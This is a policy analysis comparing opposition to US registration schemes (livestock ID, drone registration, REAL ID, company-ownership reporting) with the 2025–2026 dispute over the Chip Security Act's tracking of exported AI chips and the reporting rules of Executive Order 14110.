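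USDA held 15 public meetings in 2009, and many critics attended. They objected to the cost, the loss of privacy and the risk of being held liable for an outbreak, according to AASV, an association of pig veterinarians. Some believed that registering their "premises" would mean giving up rights to their property. This was probably a misreading, but it shows how a form can alarm people who already distrust the agency that issues it.

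Some farmers also objected on religious grounds. Wisconsin required farms to register to get a dairy licence, and many of the state's Old Order Amish said their beliefs forbade them to take part in government programmes. Scores of them gave up dairy farming, according to The Nation's *USDA Bets the Farm on Animal ID Program*.

None of these groups was very powerful alone. The Farm and Ranch Freedom Alliance's *Comments on Proposed Rule to Mandate Premises Registration* (2009) gave its membership as 600 people in 45 states, or about 13 per state. But it had many partners. In September 2009 more than 90 organisations, representing conventional and organic farmers, property-rights activists and consumers, asked Congress to stop funding NAIS, according to NFFC's *National Animal Identification System*. *Cattle ranchers say they quashed backdoor effort by feds* (2008) reported that the ranchers'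 group R-CALF claimed credit when USDA cancelled a memo that would have made many farms register.

Ranchers did the most damage to the national animal identification system by not registering. USDA had made the system voluntary in 2006, and by the end 95 per cent of eligible poultry and sheep farms had registered, but only 18 per cent of cattle farms. If a sick cow had lived on three farms, each with an independent 18 per cent chance of being registered, all three would be on the register only 0.6 per cent of the time (0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18). USDA, which had spent $150 million on the system since 2004, accepted that such low participation made it ineffective.

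Congress had also been cutting the NAIS budget, partly because key committee leaders were frustrated by USDA's slow progress. Some legislators who wanted an animal register and others who opposed one therefore had reasons to vote for the same cuts. In February 2010 the agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, abandoned NAIS.

All six conditions held by then. The mad cow case had faded from the news, and the country had avoided an outbreak like the one that devastated British farms in 2001.

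Vilsack's replacement for NAIS covered only animals that crossed state lines and would be run by the states. This concession divided the opponents. The Farm and Ranch Freedom Alliance and its partners cautiously welcomed it in their *Letter to USDA and Regulatory Working Group Regarding Animal Traceability Framework*. But many groups that had fought NAIS were soon rallying against the replacement too, according to *Foes of old animal-ID program oppose new one* (2010). The rule still took effect in 2013, after USDA agreed to accept cheap metal tags.

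The groups that remained suspicious were partly right. In 2019 USDA tried to require electronic tags but shelved the plan within three weeks of a lawsuit. In May 2024 it issued a full rule requiring them for adult cattle and bison crossing state lines. RFD-TV's *An Electronic Identification Mandate for the U.S. Cattle Industry* points out that the rule took away the cheaper tags that ranchers could use without registering any premises. The largest cattlemen's association supported the change, while R-CALF, the Farm and Ranch Freedom Alliance and a South Dakota ranchers' group sued, according to the lawyers Berry and Rumley. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2025 (Neeley 2025, *Court*), and in March 2026 the ranchers asked the court to strike down the rule (R-CALF USA 2026).

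Even so, the 2024 rule is much narrower than the 2005 plan. It does not cover backyard hens or most young cattle, and it requires nothing of people whose animals never leave the state.

### Hobby drones

In 2012 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", a protection for hobbyists that *DC Circuit Shoots Down Drone Regulations* (Spivak and Deeks, 2017) attributes to successful lobbying. As drones became popular, people began to worry that they would spy on homes or hit airliners. In December 2015 the FAA ordered hobbyists to register any drone weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds (250 grams to 25 kilograms). They had to file their names and addresses, pay $5, and mark each drone with a number. An owner who didn't register could face up to three years in prison.

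The main opponent of drone registration was John Taylor, a lawyer near Washington who flew drones for fun and described himself as a libertarian. He argued his own case in the federal appeals court, and TechFreedom, a technology think tank, filed a brief in support. Jonathan Rupprecht, a lawyer who worked with Taylor, complained that nobody checked whether registrants gave their real names, according to Air & Space's *Court Strikes Down Drone Registration Requirement*. He thought the government should either register drones properly, as it would a gun, or not register them at all.

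In May 2017 the court ruled for Taylor. Judge Brett Kavanaugh (2017), in *Taylor v. Huerta*, found that the FAA had made exactly the kind of rule that Congress had forbidden, and remarked that "statutory interpretation does not get much simpler". But he also noted that Congress could change the law.

Congress restored the register in less than seven months. The annual defence authorisation, which President Trump signed on 12 December 2017, ordered that the old rules "shall be restored to effect", as quoted by Rupprecht Law. To stop this, opponents would have had to persuade Congress to remove one sentence from a bill that pays for the armed forces, and few groups were trying. The drone industry wanted the register, perhaps because people would accept more drones if they trusted them. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, applauded Congress, and the main association of private pilots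 also supported the change, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA brings back drone registration* (2017).

The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobbyists, hardly resisted. It had welcomed Taylor's victory, but it now said registration made sense above a suitable weight and urged members to obey. By May 2017, 764,830 hobbyists had registered. Having so many ordinary people affected should have helped the opponents, but a $5 form was apparently too small a burden to make those people angry.

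Section 926(a), the similar ban on creating a gun register by regulation, has lasted 40 years because gun owners have enough allies to defend it. Drone hobbyists had the same kind of legal protection from a 2012 ban, but Congress repealed that ban entirely in 2018, at the first serious attempt to remove it.

Registration then led to closer tracking. When Congress restored the register, a committee was already drafting recommendations on identifying drones in flight, according to AOPA's *Drone registration requirement returns*. The resulting rule, Remote ID, requires most drones to broadcast a serial number and location while they fly. A hobbyist and a drone shop sued, arguing that this amounted to a search without a warrant, but an appeals court rejected the challenge in 2022 (Justia's *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson*). Rupprecht, who represented the plaintiffs, says the Academy of Model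 Aeronautics stayed silent.

People who had seen the $5 form as a first step could claim they had been right, since a list of owners had become a system for locating their drones. But the weight threshold did not change. In 2019 the Chinese manufacturer DJI began selling a 249-gram drone, one gram below the threshold, which people who flew only for fun did not have to register. The rules became more intrusive for owners already on the register but did not extend to lighter drones. This suggests that large chip owners have more to fear from later rules than people with small machines.

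### REAL ID

The REAL ID Act of 2005 set federal standards for state driving licences. States would have to check each applicant's documents with the issuer, put certain personal details on a machine-readable card, and link their licence databases. Supporters wanted to stop terrorists and illegal immigrants from using false identities, and pointed out that some of the hijackers of 11 September 2001 had obtained licences while in the country illegally.

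Representative James Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican, attached the REAL ID Act to a military spending bill, according to CBS News' *States Buck Fed Plan For National ID*. The Senate passed the bill by 100 votes to 0, but few senators would have voted against funding for troops in Iraq because they objected to new rules for driving licences.

Resistance began once states worked out the cost. State associations estimated it at $11 billion, while Congress had expected $100 million, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Resistance rises to US law that requires stricter ID standards*. The federal government estimated $14.6 billion for the states plus $7.9 billion for individuals (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2007). Civil libertarians argued that 50 linked databases amounted to one national database. Sensenbrenner denied that the law created a national identity card and dismissed the critics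 as "the far left and the far right joining in the middle".

The alliance against REAL ID included the American Conservative Union, the National Organization for Women, the National Governors Association and the ACLU itself, according to the ACLU's *Yes States Really Reject Real ID*. Gun Owners of America also joined, which suggests, more strongly than a newsletter article does, that gun-rights groups will fight a register that does not mention guns. But REAL ID affected nearly every adult who drove, including the group's members, whereas a data-centre register would affect hardly any of those members.

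James Guest, a Republican state representative from Missouri, organised a loose coalition of lawmakers in 34 states against the Real ID Act. In January 2007, Maine became the first state to reject the Act, with a resolution refusing to comply that passed the state House by 137 to 4 and the state Senate unanimously (ACLU's *Maine Becomes First State to Reject Flawed Real ID Act*). Montana, which later became the first state with a right-to-compute law, prohibited compliance. By 2012, 25 states had rejected the Act in some form, and 15 of those had laws against complying.

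The states could refuse because the federal government generally cannot order them to run a federal programme. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1997 in a case about background checks on gun buyers. A Department of Homeland Security official told legislators that REAL ID was voluntary for this reason, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States’ Rebellion at Real ID Echoes in Congress* (2007). The only penalty for refusing was that a state's residents would not be able to use their licences to board a plane or enter a federal building.

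The department would have had to turn away millions of passengers to carry out this threat. As the deadline approached in March 2008, Montana's attorney general told the department that the state could not legally comply, and it accepted Montana's licences anyway (ACLU's *Montana and DHS Go to Eye-to-Eye, and DHS Blinks*). Maine was the last state to get an extension, according to Insurance Journal (2008). More postponements followed. In 2012 the ACLU called REAL ID "effectively dead", noting that only four federal employees worked on it full-time.

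The ACLU was wrong, though this did not become clear for another 13 years. States gradually upgraded their licences, and many, including Montana from 2017, let drivers choose between a compliant card and an ordinary one. This choice weakened the privacy objection. Each state that gave in also made the threat more credible against the rest, because turning away travellers from three states is much easier than turning away travellers from 25. Airport enforcement began on 7 May 2025, 17 years after the original deadline (Jaffin, 2026, *REAL ID enforcement is here*).

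The REAL ID requirement is less strict than its sponsors intended. Travellers without accepted identification can still try to fly by paying $45 for another identity check, according to Money Talks News' *Flying for the Holidays Without a REAL ID Costs $45* (2026). But opponents who had hoped for repeal won only a long delay.

### Company owners

The Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned or controlled them. Companies had to file each owner's name, date of birth, address and identity document number. According to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*, supporters said the information would help the authorities uncover money laundering through shell companies. Congress included the Act in the annual defence authorisation bill, which it enacted on 1 January 2021 over the veto of President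 Trump, who had objected to other parts of the bill.

The Corporate Transparency Act exempted many large companies, whereas AI registers usually exempt small ones. An American company with more than 20 full-time employees and more than $5 million in annual sales generally did not have to report its owners, on the theory that criminals prefer companies with no real business. This exemption kept many of the country's best-funded lobbyists out of the fight. Banks, which already had to ask many business customers who owned them, mostly supported the Act.

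Small companies objected to the Corporate Transparency Act's ownership-reporting rule once they had to file. The rule covered about 32 million companies and took effect on 1 January 2024, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The Treasury estimated that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report. Few companies would sue over that amount on their own, but small businesses already had associations with lawyers. The National Small Business Association and the National Federation of Independent Business both backed lawsuits, arguing that regulating companies was mainly up to the states and that the Act invaded owners' privacy.

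Judges in Texas blocked the Act nationwide in December 2024 and January 2025. But the Supreme Court lifted the first order in January 2025, the second was lifted in February, and the Treasury set a new filing deadline of 21 March.

The new Trump administration then gave the opponents the relief they had not won in court. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury said it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or domestic companies, and later that month it issued an interim rule exempting them. About 20,000 foreign companies still had to file, so the register had lost more than 99.9 per cent of its intended coverage without a vote in Congress. The Act lets the Treasury secretary exempt a class of companies if their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to law enforcement, but Congress probably did not expect a secretary to exempt nearly everyone.

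In August 2026, a final rule made the exemption from beneficial ownership reporting permanent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "a victory for common sense" in the department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The Treasury will also delete the information that Americans had already filed. Banks must still collect ownership details from many companies that open accounts, which leaves investigators another source.

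The exemption for domestic companies may not be permanent. The Corporate Transparency Act is still law, and Butler Snow, in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, doubts that the rule has ended the Act's reach over those companies for good. A later Treasury secretary could begin withdrawing the exemption. Deleting the records would make restoring the reporting requirement more expensive, as it did with Canada's long-gun registry, because millions of companies would have to file again.

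### How long each victory lasted

The table applies the six conditions to seven decisions. For the votes in Congress, the last condition covers only whether the measure stood alone, because reluctant implementers matter mostly after a law has passed.

| Condition | Clipper, 1993–96 | Livestock, 2005–10 | Drones, 2017 | REAL ID, 2005 | REAL ID, 2007–12 | Company owners, 2021 | Company owners, 2025 |
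|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents defend the status quo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Many ordinary people expect to register | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No exemption has split the opponents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Workability is in doubt | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| No recent event makes inaction costly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
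| Stands alone or relies on reluctant implementers | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Dropped | Dropped | Restored | Passed | Delayed | Passed | Withdrawn for US companies |

The results mostly fit. Opponents had at least five of the six conditions when they stopped Clipper, NAIS and the early enforcement of REAL ID, and no more than three when Congress acted against them. Someone who didn't know the results might fill in a few boxes differently, especially those about recent events. The conditions also leave out some causes. Drone hobbyists and the drone industry were split because the industry had wanted the register all along, not because of an exemption. The withdrawal of the ownership register in 2025 owed more to a change of president than to any of the six conditions.

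The sixth condition stands out because Congress enacted or restored three registers, all as part of defence legislation. Opponents of REAL ID and of the ownership register had to fight them mostly after they became law.

The victory in court was the shortest-lived, because Taylor established only that an agency lacked authority, which Congress could grant. Opponents who won during implementation held off the requirements for longer, but these remained law and could be revived when circumstances changed. REAL ID was revived after a long delay, and the company ownership register could be too.

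Neither Clipper nor NAIS had its own statute that officials could later revive, and their opponents had the most lasting success. No American law has since required people to deposit their encryption keys with the government, and the 2024 livestock rule came 14 years after NAIS ended and covers far fewer farms. But both schemes failed largely because customers didn't buy Clipper devices and ranchers didn't join NAIS, and chip owners would find it harder to refuse. USDA needed hundreds of thousands of cattle farms to sign up, while a data-centre register would need filings from perhaps a few hundred companies, many of which depend on the government for export licences or contracts.

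## The dispute over tracking exported AI chips, 2025 to 2026

Since May 2025 Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies check that the advanced AI chips they export do not end up in China or other forbidden destinations. The act would not require chip owners in the United States to register. But it has advanced further than any other American proposal to verify the location of compute, so it provides the best evidence so far of who would oppose one. By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

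### From location checks to a choice of methods

Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, introduced the act, and members of both parties sponsored a matching House bill, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The act would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export. Exporters would have had to report if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user.

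The 2025 text went further than most of the debate about it suggested. It would have let the department record the location and user of each exported chip and require licence holders to supply this information. Such a record would have been a chip register, though only for chips abroad. The text would also have required the department to study stronger measures, such as ways to modify how illegally acquired chips work. It did not require a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely), but people who feared one could cite this clause.

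The 2025 text defined chips by their export-control category, and some of those categories included Nvidia's fastest gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090. Some gamers complained online about the idea of a graphics card that reports its location. The bill covered only exports, so an American who bought the card in the United States would not have had to do anything. Still, the complaint had some basis, because a manufacturer might well put the same software on every card it makes.

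In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the bill by 42 votes to 0. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main changes. Commerce would have up to a year to act, and it could accept a "physical security mechanism", including periodic audits at the buyer's site, in place of a technical one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three kinds of check that the bill would permit: inspections, signed statements from companies, and signals that a chip responds to. A check would no longer have to locate each chip, only to show, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether someone had illegally diverted it.

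Rehman thinks the committee weakened the bill too much. A year is a long time in AI, and inspections on predictable dates reveal less than unannounced ones. Rehman, who has no legal training, suspects that the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chip makers' main lobby, got the deadline extended. This is plausible because critics had called 180 days unrealistic, but it is only a guess.

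The choice of method matters more than the deadline. If Commerce required signals, chip makers would have to support a worldwide system of checks. If it accepted signed statements alone, the act would add little to the know-your-customer rules exporters already follow. Because the committee's version leaves this choice to Commerce, a legislator could vote for it without deciding how closely the government should track chips.

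### What the chip makers feared

Nvidia worries most about customers' trust. If a Gulf government planning to buy 50,000 chips for its ministries learned that American law required each one to answer signals from a server, its officials might wonder what else the chips could do and consider buying from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei instead. Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips in the summer of 2025, and the publication Transformer thought the tracking bill had contributed to their suspicion. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and that adding them would be a mistake, citing the Clipper chip as a warning.

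The Clipper comparison is stronger as a point about foreign sales than about privacy, because a timed signal does not reveal the data the chip is processing. The comparison better fits the clause about altering illegally acquired chips, because a government that can change how a chip works has power over its owner.

The risk of losing sales to Huawei was also easy to exaggerate. Transformer noted that Huawei's chips were still far behind Nvidia's in quality and scale. The act would apply equally to every American chip maker, so a customer could not avoid it by switching from Nvidia to AMD. China had also become a smaller part of the argument by the end of 2026, when Nvidia was telling investors to expect no data-centre chip revenue there. The customers Nvidia still had to reassure were in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf.

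In July 2025 seven trade associations, including the SIA and TechNet, wrote to the House committee against the bill. They said that nobody had tested location checks on a global scale or against determined adversaries, and that a rushed security feature could give hackers a way in. Many data centres are air-gapped, with little or no internet connection, so a chip there could not respond to a remote signal. The associations wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency, to study the technology before Congress required anything. In the meantime, they wanted more money for the agencies that already enforce export rules.

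Supporters had answers to several of these points. Nvidia has acknowledged that its chips can already gather the necessary data, and researchers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which funds Transformer's publisher, told Transformer that the cryptographic key such a check relies on is already in the processors. If so, chip makers could add the check through a software update, which one research group thought might take six months, rather than a chip redesign, which takes two or three years. The committee's version also dealt with the air-gapped sites, because an inspector can visit a building with no internet connection.

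The associations' best argument was that tracking would miss remote use. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips will all pass a location check. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Andy Kim asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about companies that rent out computing power. Huang said that he often could not know the final users "because obviously they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Remote use is a good reason to add checks on cloud customers, but smuggling is a separate problem, so it is a weak reason to oppose checks on smuggled chips.

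### Whether tracking would work, and what it would cost

The associations had proposed that an agency study the technology. In September 2026, a study came instead from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *Tracking AI Chips* contains findings that support each side. It finds that the government could introduce location verification "for a feasible but non-trivial cost", and that the checks would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also finds significant shortcomings that supporters had mostly neglected.

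CSET compared the methods on whether officials could verify the result, how accurate and secure each method was, and how often they could repeat it. It preferred timed signals, followed by physical inspections where a signal suggested a problem. Inspections alone would cost more as the number of chips grew. CSET rated timed signals as more robust than video inspections or mailing chips to an inspector, so it would probably be less keen than Avellar and Grunewald on having owners send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy.

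Timed signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels 20 miles and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so even a small network delay reduces accuracy, and the servers that send the signals have to be fairly close to the chips. An error of 20 miles might leave officials unsure whether a chip was in Singapore or just across the strait in Malaysia, but it would not make them confuse Singapore with mainland China, more than 1,000 miles away. This is precise enough for most export enforcement, though far too imprecise to identify a particular house.

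The servers would be cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group that has done much of the work on location checks, estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. The total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year is at most about half a per cent of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia made from less advanced chips in China in one recent quarter.

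Following up the results would cost more. If the system covered a million chips and 0.1 per cent of them failed the check each month for innocent reasons, such as a network fault, there would be 1,000 false alarms a month. If each one needed its own two-day visit, the government would need about 100 inspectors just to handle them. One visit could settle many alarms, because chips sit together in large buildings, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which would have to follow them up, is already short of staff. The trade associations were right that a law without money for enforcement would achieve little. They were less convincing in treating the money as an alternative to the checks, since checks that gave inspectors good leads would save them wasted trips.

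CSET's advice on running the system bears on registration because it recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, and it would have to keep an up-to-date list of exported chips and their approved locations. CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers, because a chip maker that ran them would be checking its own customers. It also suggests letting companies choose their own method at first, after which BIS could impose the one that worked best. The committee's version allows that approach, so a company that began with signed statements could later be required to answer signals.

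### Who joined, and who stayed away

The opponents were mainly the companies that would have to comply and their associations. The seven signatories of the 2025 letter represented chip makers, electronics firms, mobile networks, internet companies and cybersecurity companies.

The White House usually leaned towards the industry, though its AI plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification. Later that year, the White House backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove the Gain AI Act, a related measure, from the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act would have made chip makers offer their best chips to American buyers before selling them to China.

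Supporters of the Chip Security Act had less in common. The conservative think tanks American Compass and the Foundation for American Innovation, along with Heritage Action, the campaigning arm of the Heritage Foundation, mostly wanted to keep American technology from a rival. AI-safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation shared that aim, and some people in the movement also hope countries will one day use similar checks to verify an agreement on AI. Firms that sell tracking technology would gain customers. Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers fits this side at least as well as it fits Nvidia's, because principled advocates and firms with a commercial interest were asking for the same law.

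None of the seven signatories was a privacy or gun-rights group, and neither kind of group played a visible part in the 2026 negotiations. Both had reason to fear spillover from the Chip Security Act, which would put a location check on general-purpose hardware, allowed a government list of users in its original text, and briefly covered gaming cards. If a shared fear of spillover were enough to bring unrelated groups into a broad coalition, some sign of one should have appeared here.

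One likely reason it did not is that the people under surveillance would be foreigners. Data-centre operators in Kuala Lumpur are not constituents of any US senator, and American gun owners would have nothing to register. China's government complained most loudly. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July 2026 that it had denounced the move to put the act and two other export measures into the defence bill. American privacy groups would not want to be quoted alongside Beijing, and the act's sponsors could treat the complaint as evidence that the act would work.

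Staying away may also have been sensible, since a law about chips in Malaysia may not raise the chance of domestic registration enough to justify a campaign. Some risk remains, for the reason Volokh gives about costs. Once the servers exist and every new chip can respond to them, extending the checks to American data centres would require a change in the law but very little new equipment.

### Nvidia changes its position

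The SIA, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the remark, according to Newsroom America.

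Foster wanted the bill to pass, so his account alone is not conclusive. The statements from Nvidia and the SIA may not conflict, since Nvidia could have meant that its own newest chips were able to answer a signal, while the SIA was speaking for every member and every data centre. Nvidia soon gave Foster's account some support by announcing on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that Nvidia would also apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to its servers worldwide. Those rules address remote use, which location checks miss, and they particularly affect companies with operations in Malaysia and Singapore.

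Voltgrid News reported that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement. The trade associations had said that "tens of millions" of chips and servers would have to be tracked, so Nvidia had covered at most 1 per cent of that number. This is far more than a laboratory demonstration but well short of proof that tracking works everywhere. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept the software, so Nvidia had not entirely dropped its argument about trust.

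The announcement also gave Nvidia something to gain from a tracking law. Previously, a mandate could only have driven customers away. Once Nvidia required tracking voluntarily, customers who disliked the software could buy from AMD instead, unless a law made AMD require it too. Nvidia has not said that this influenced its position, but large companies commonly stop fighting a rule for this reason.

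These commercial reasons are difficult to separate from the scandal that surrounded them. Huang left Nvidia in November amid reports of extramarital affairs, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied for him. He has admitted a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed that month over concerns that it helped divert chips to China, as The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) reported.

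More serious claims remain unproven. American intelligence agencies reportedly concluded that the former executive was a Chinese asset, according to Mollman (2026), in *Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny*. That does not show that Nvidia knew of any diversion or helped with it, and the company denies allowing anyone to evade export controls. On 3 December a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, though inquiries by the department and by Nvidia's board had still been open days earlier.

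In 2025 Huang denied that there was any evidence of chips being diverted. Under oath at the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The associations had asked Congress to establish how large the problem was before it legislated. Huang's answer was the hearing's most important result for the Chip Security Act, because senators who wanted to delay the bill could no longer quote the head of the largest chip maker as saying that there was no problem.

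The scandal also made it risky for Republicans to be seen helping Nvidia. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described many of them signalling support for tighter controls in late November. In his opening statement, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), a phrase that might have alarmed a free-market group at another time.

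### Two attempts at the defence bill

On the day of the hearing, Scott agreed to let three export-control bills into the defence authorisation. According to Faisal, he was the last legislator whose approval they needed. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced generation, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Congressional leaders expected to publish the final text within days and could still change it until then.

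The Gain AI Act had failed at the same stage a year earlier. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored it and later the AI Overwatch Act, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight him, and asked whether Huang was now "for it". Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks was referring to. Banks was not neutral, but nobody disputes that Nvidia lobbied against his bill or that negotiators removed it.

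The two attempts show how much a must-pass bill depends on a few people. In 2025 Nvidia had the White House on its side and did not need 41 senators to block the Gain AI Act, because the negotiators could drop it in private. In 2026 keeping Scott from agreeing would have been enough, but he gave his approval shortly before opening the televised hearing with Huang. By then Trump had said he did not want China to have Blackwell chips, although he had also pressed Nvidia to take Huang back, so the company could not be sure he would help it again.

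The scandal was only part of the reason the bill passed. The 42–0 committee vote came eight months before Huang's resignation, and the plan to put the export measures into the defence bill was already at least four months old. Nvidia had also begun to tighten its checks in Southeast Asia before Huang left, according to a report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The scandal probably left no one willing to stop the bill quietly. That may have been decisive, since quiet removal had worked the year before.

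### The conditions before and after

The table shows how the six conditions for blocking a register applied to the Chip Security Act at the end of 2025, when it had stalled, and in December 2026.

| Condition | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents defend the status quo | Yes | Yes |
| Many ordinary people expect to register | No | No |
| No exemption has split the opponents | Yes | Yes |
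| Workability is in doubt | Yes | Disputed |
| No recent event makes inaction costly | Yes | No |
| Stands alone or relies on reluctant implementers | Yes | No |
| Result | Stalled | Leaders agreed to include it in the defence bill |

The opponents had five conditions in their favour when the bill stalled and two when leaders accepted it, which is roughly the pattern in the older American cases. The committee vote in March 2026 fits this pattern less well. It was still a standalone bill, the SIA still doubted that it would work, and the Huang scandal had not happened, yet no member voted against it. Committee members can support a popular bill and expect someone else to stop it later, but a unanimous vote still suggests that the opponents were weaker than four or five favourable conditions would imply.

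The opposition may have been weak because few Americans ever expected the act to apply to them, so Nvidia and the trade associations had to rely on access to officials. This influence can be very effective, as the removal of the Gain AI Act showed, but it can disappear within weeks when officials have reason to keep their distance. The NRA's leaders have also been involved in scandals, but its members kept opposing gun registers.

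The opponents did not split when the permitted methods changed, so the table has "Yes" in both columns for exemptions. The SIA was still objecting in the month of the committee vote. The looser text did more to help undecided legislators, who could tell a chip maker in their state that it might be able to comply through audits.

If the act becomes law, the opponents' best chance will be at the Commerce Department, which will decide what counts as an adequate check. The department has allowed sales of H200s to China since January 2026, so it may be reluctant to choose the strictest method. The week Scott approved the bill, his committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Under that scrutiny, Lutnick might want to look strict by demanding signals from every chip, but the rule would not be due for a year, and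 senators may have lost interest by then.

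## Disputes over reporting and registering AI models, 2023 to 2026

While Congress argued over chips sent abroad, separate disputes arose over companies that train models in the United States. They began in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required those companies to report their largest training runs and computing sites. President Trump revoked the order 15 months later. New York has since created a register of large AI developers, and bills in Congress would create a national one.

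### What Executive Order 14110 required

A company had to report to the Commerce Department if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen. The report had to cover how the company protected the model from theft, who held the weights and how the model performed in safety tests.

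The order also required anyone who acquired or owned a large enough computing cluster to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, so the two thresholds were aimed at much the same companies.

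Biden demanded this information under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, companies would report any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and answer follow-up questions. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to have anything to report.

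An earlier proposal, from January 2024, would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It used emergency powers over foreign threats instead of the Defense Production Act, and it built on an order that Trump had signed the day before he left office in 2021.

Free-market groups argued that a law for mobilising industry in wartime gave the government no authority to demand regular reports on software. Companies worried more about how often they would have to report and whether their trade secrets would be safe. Cloud companies warned that foreign customers would switch to providers outside the United States, an argument similar to Nvidia's about location checks. Start-ups and most open-source developers were far below the thresholds, but the order let the commerce secretary change those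 thresholds, so those who feared a wider register had some reason to object.

### How much the opponents had to do with the revocation

Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, along with nearly 80 of Biden's other executive actions. BIS had not finished either rule by then.

The order's opponents deserve some of the credit for its revocation. It was one of very few Biden orders that the 2024 Republican platform mentioned by name or subject, so somebody had persuaded the platform's drafters that it mattered. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, also endorsed Trump in July 2024, partly because of AI policy. But few Americans based their vote on AI, and Trump would probably have revoked the order anyway because it was Biden's. If Kamala Harris had won, the same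 opponents would probably have faced a finished reporting rule by the end of 2025.

Biden's opponents also benefited because he used an executive order, which a new president can cancel with a signature. The company-ownership register is based on a statute, so a later Treasury secretary could bring it back.

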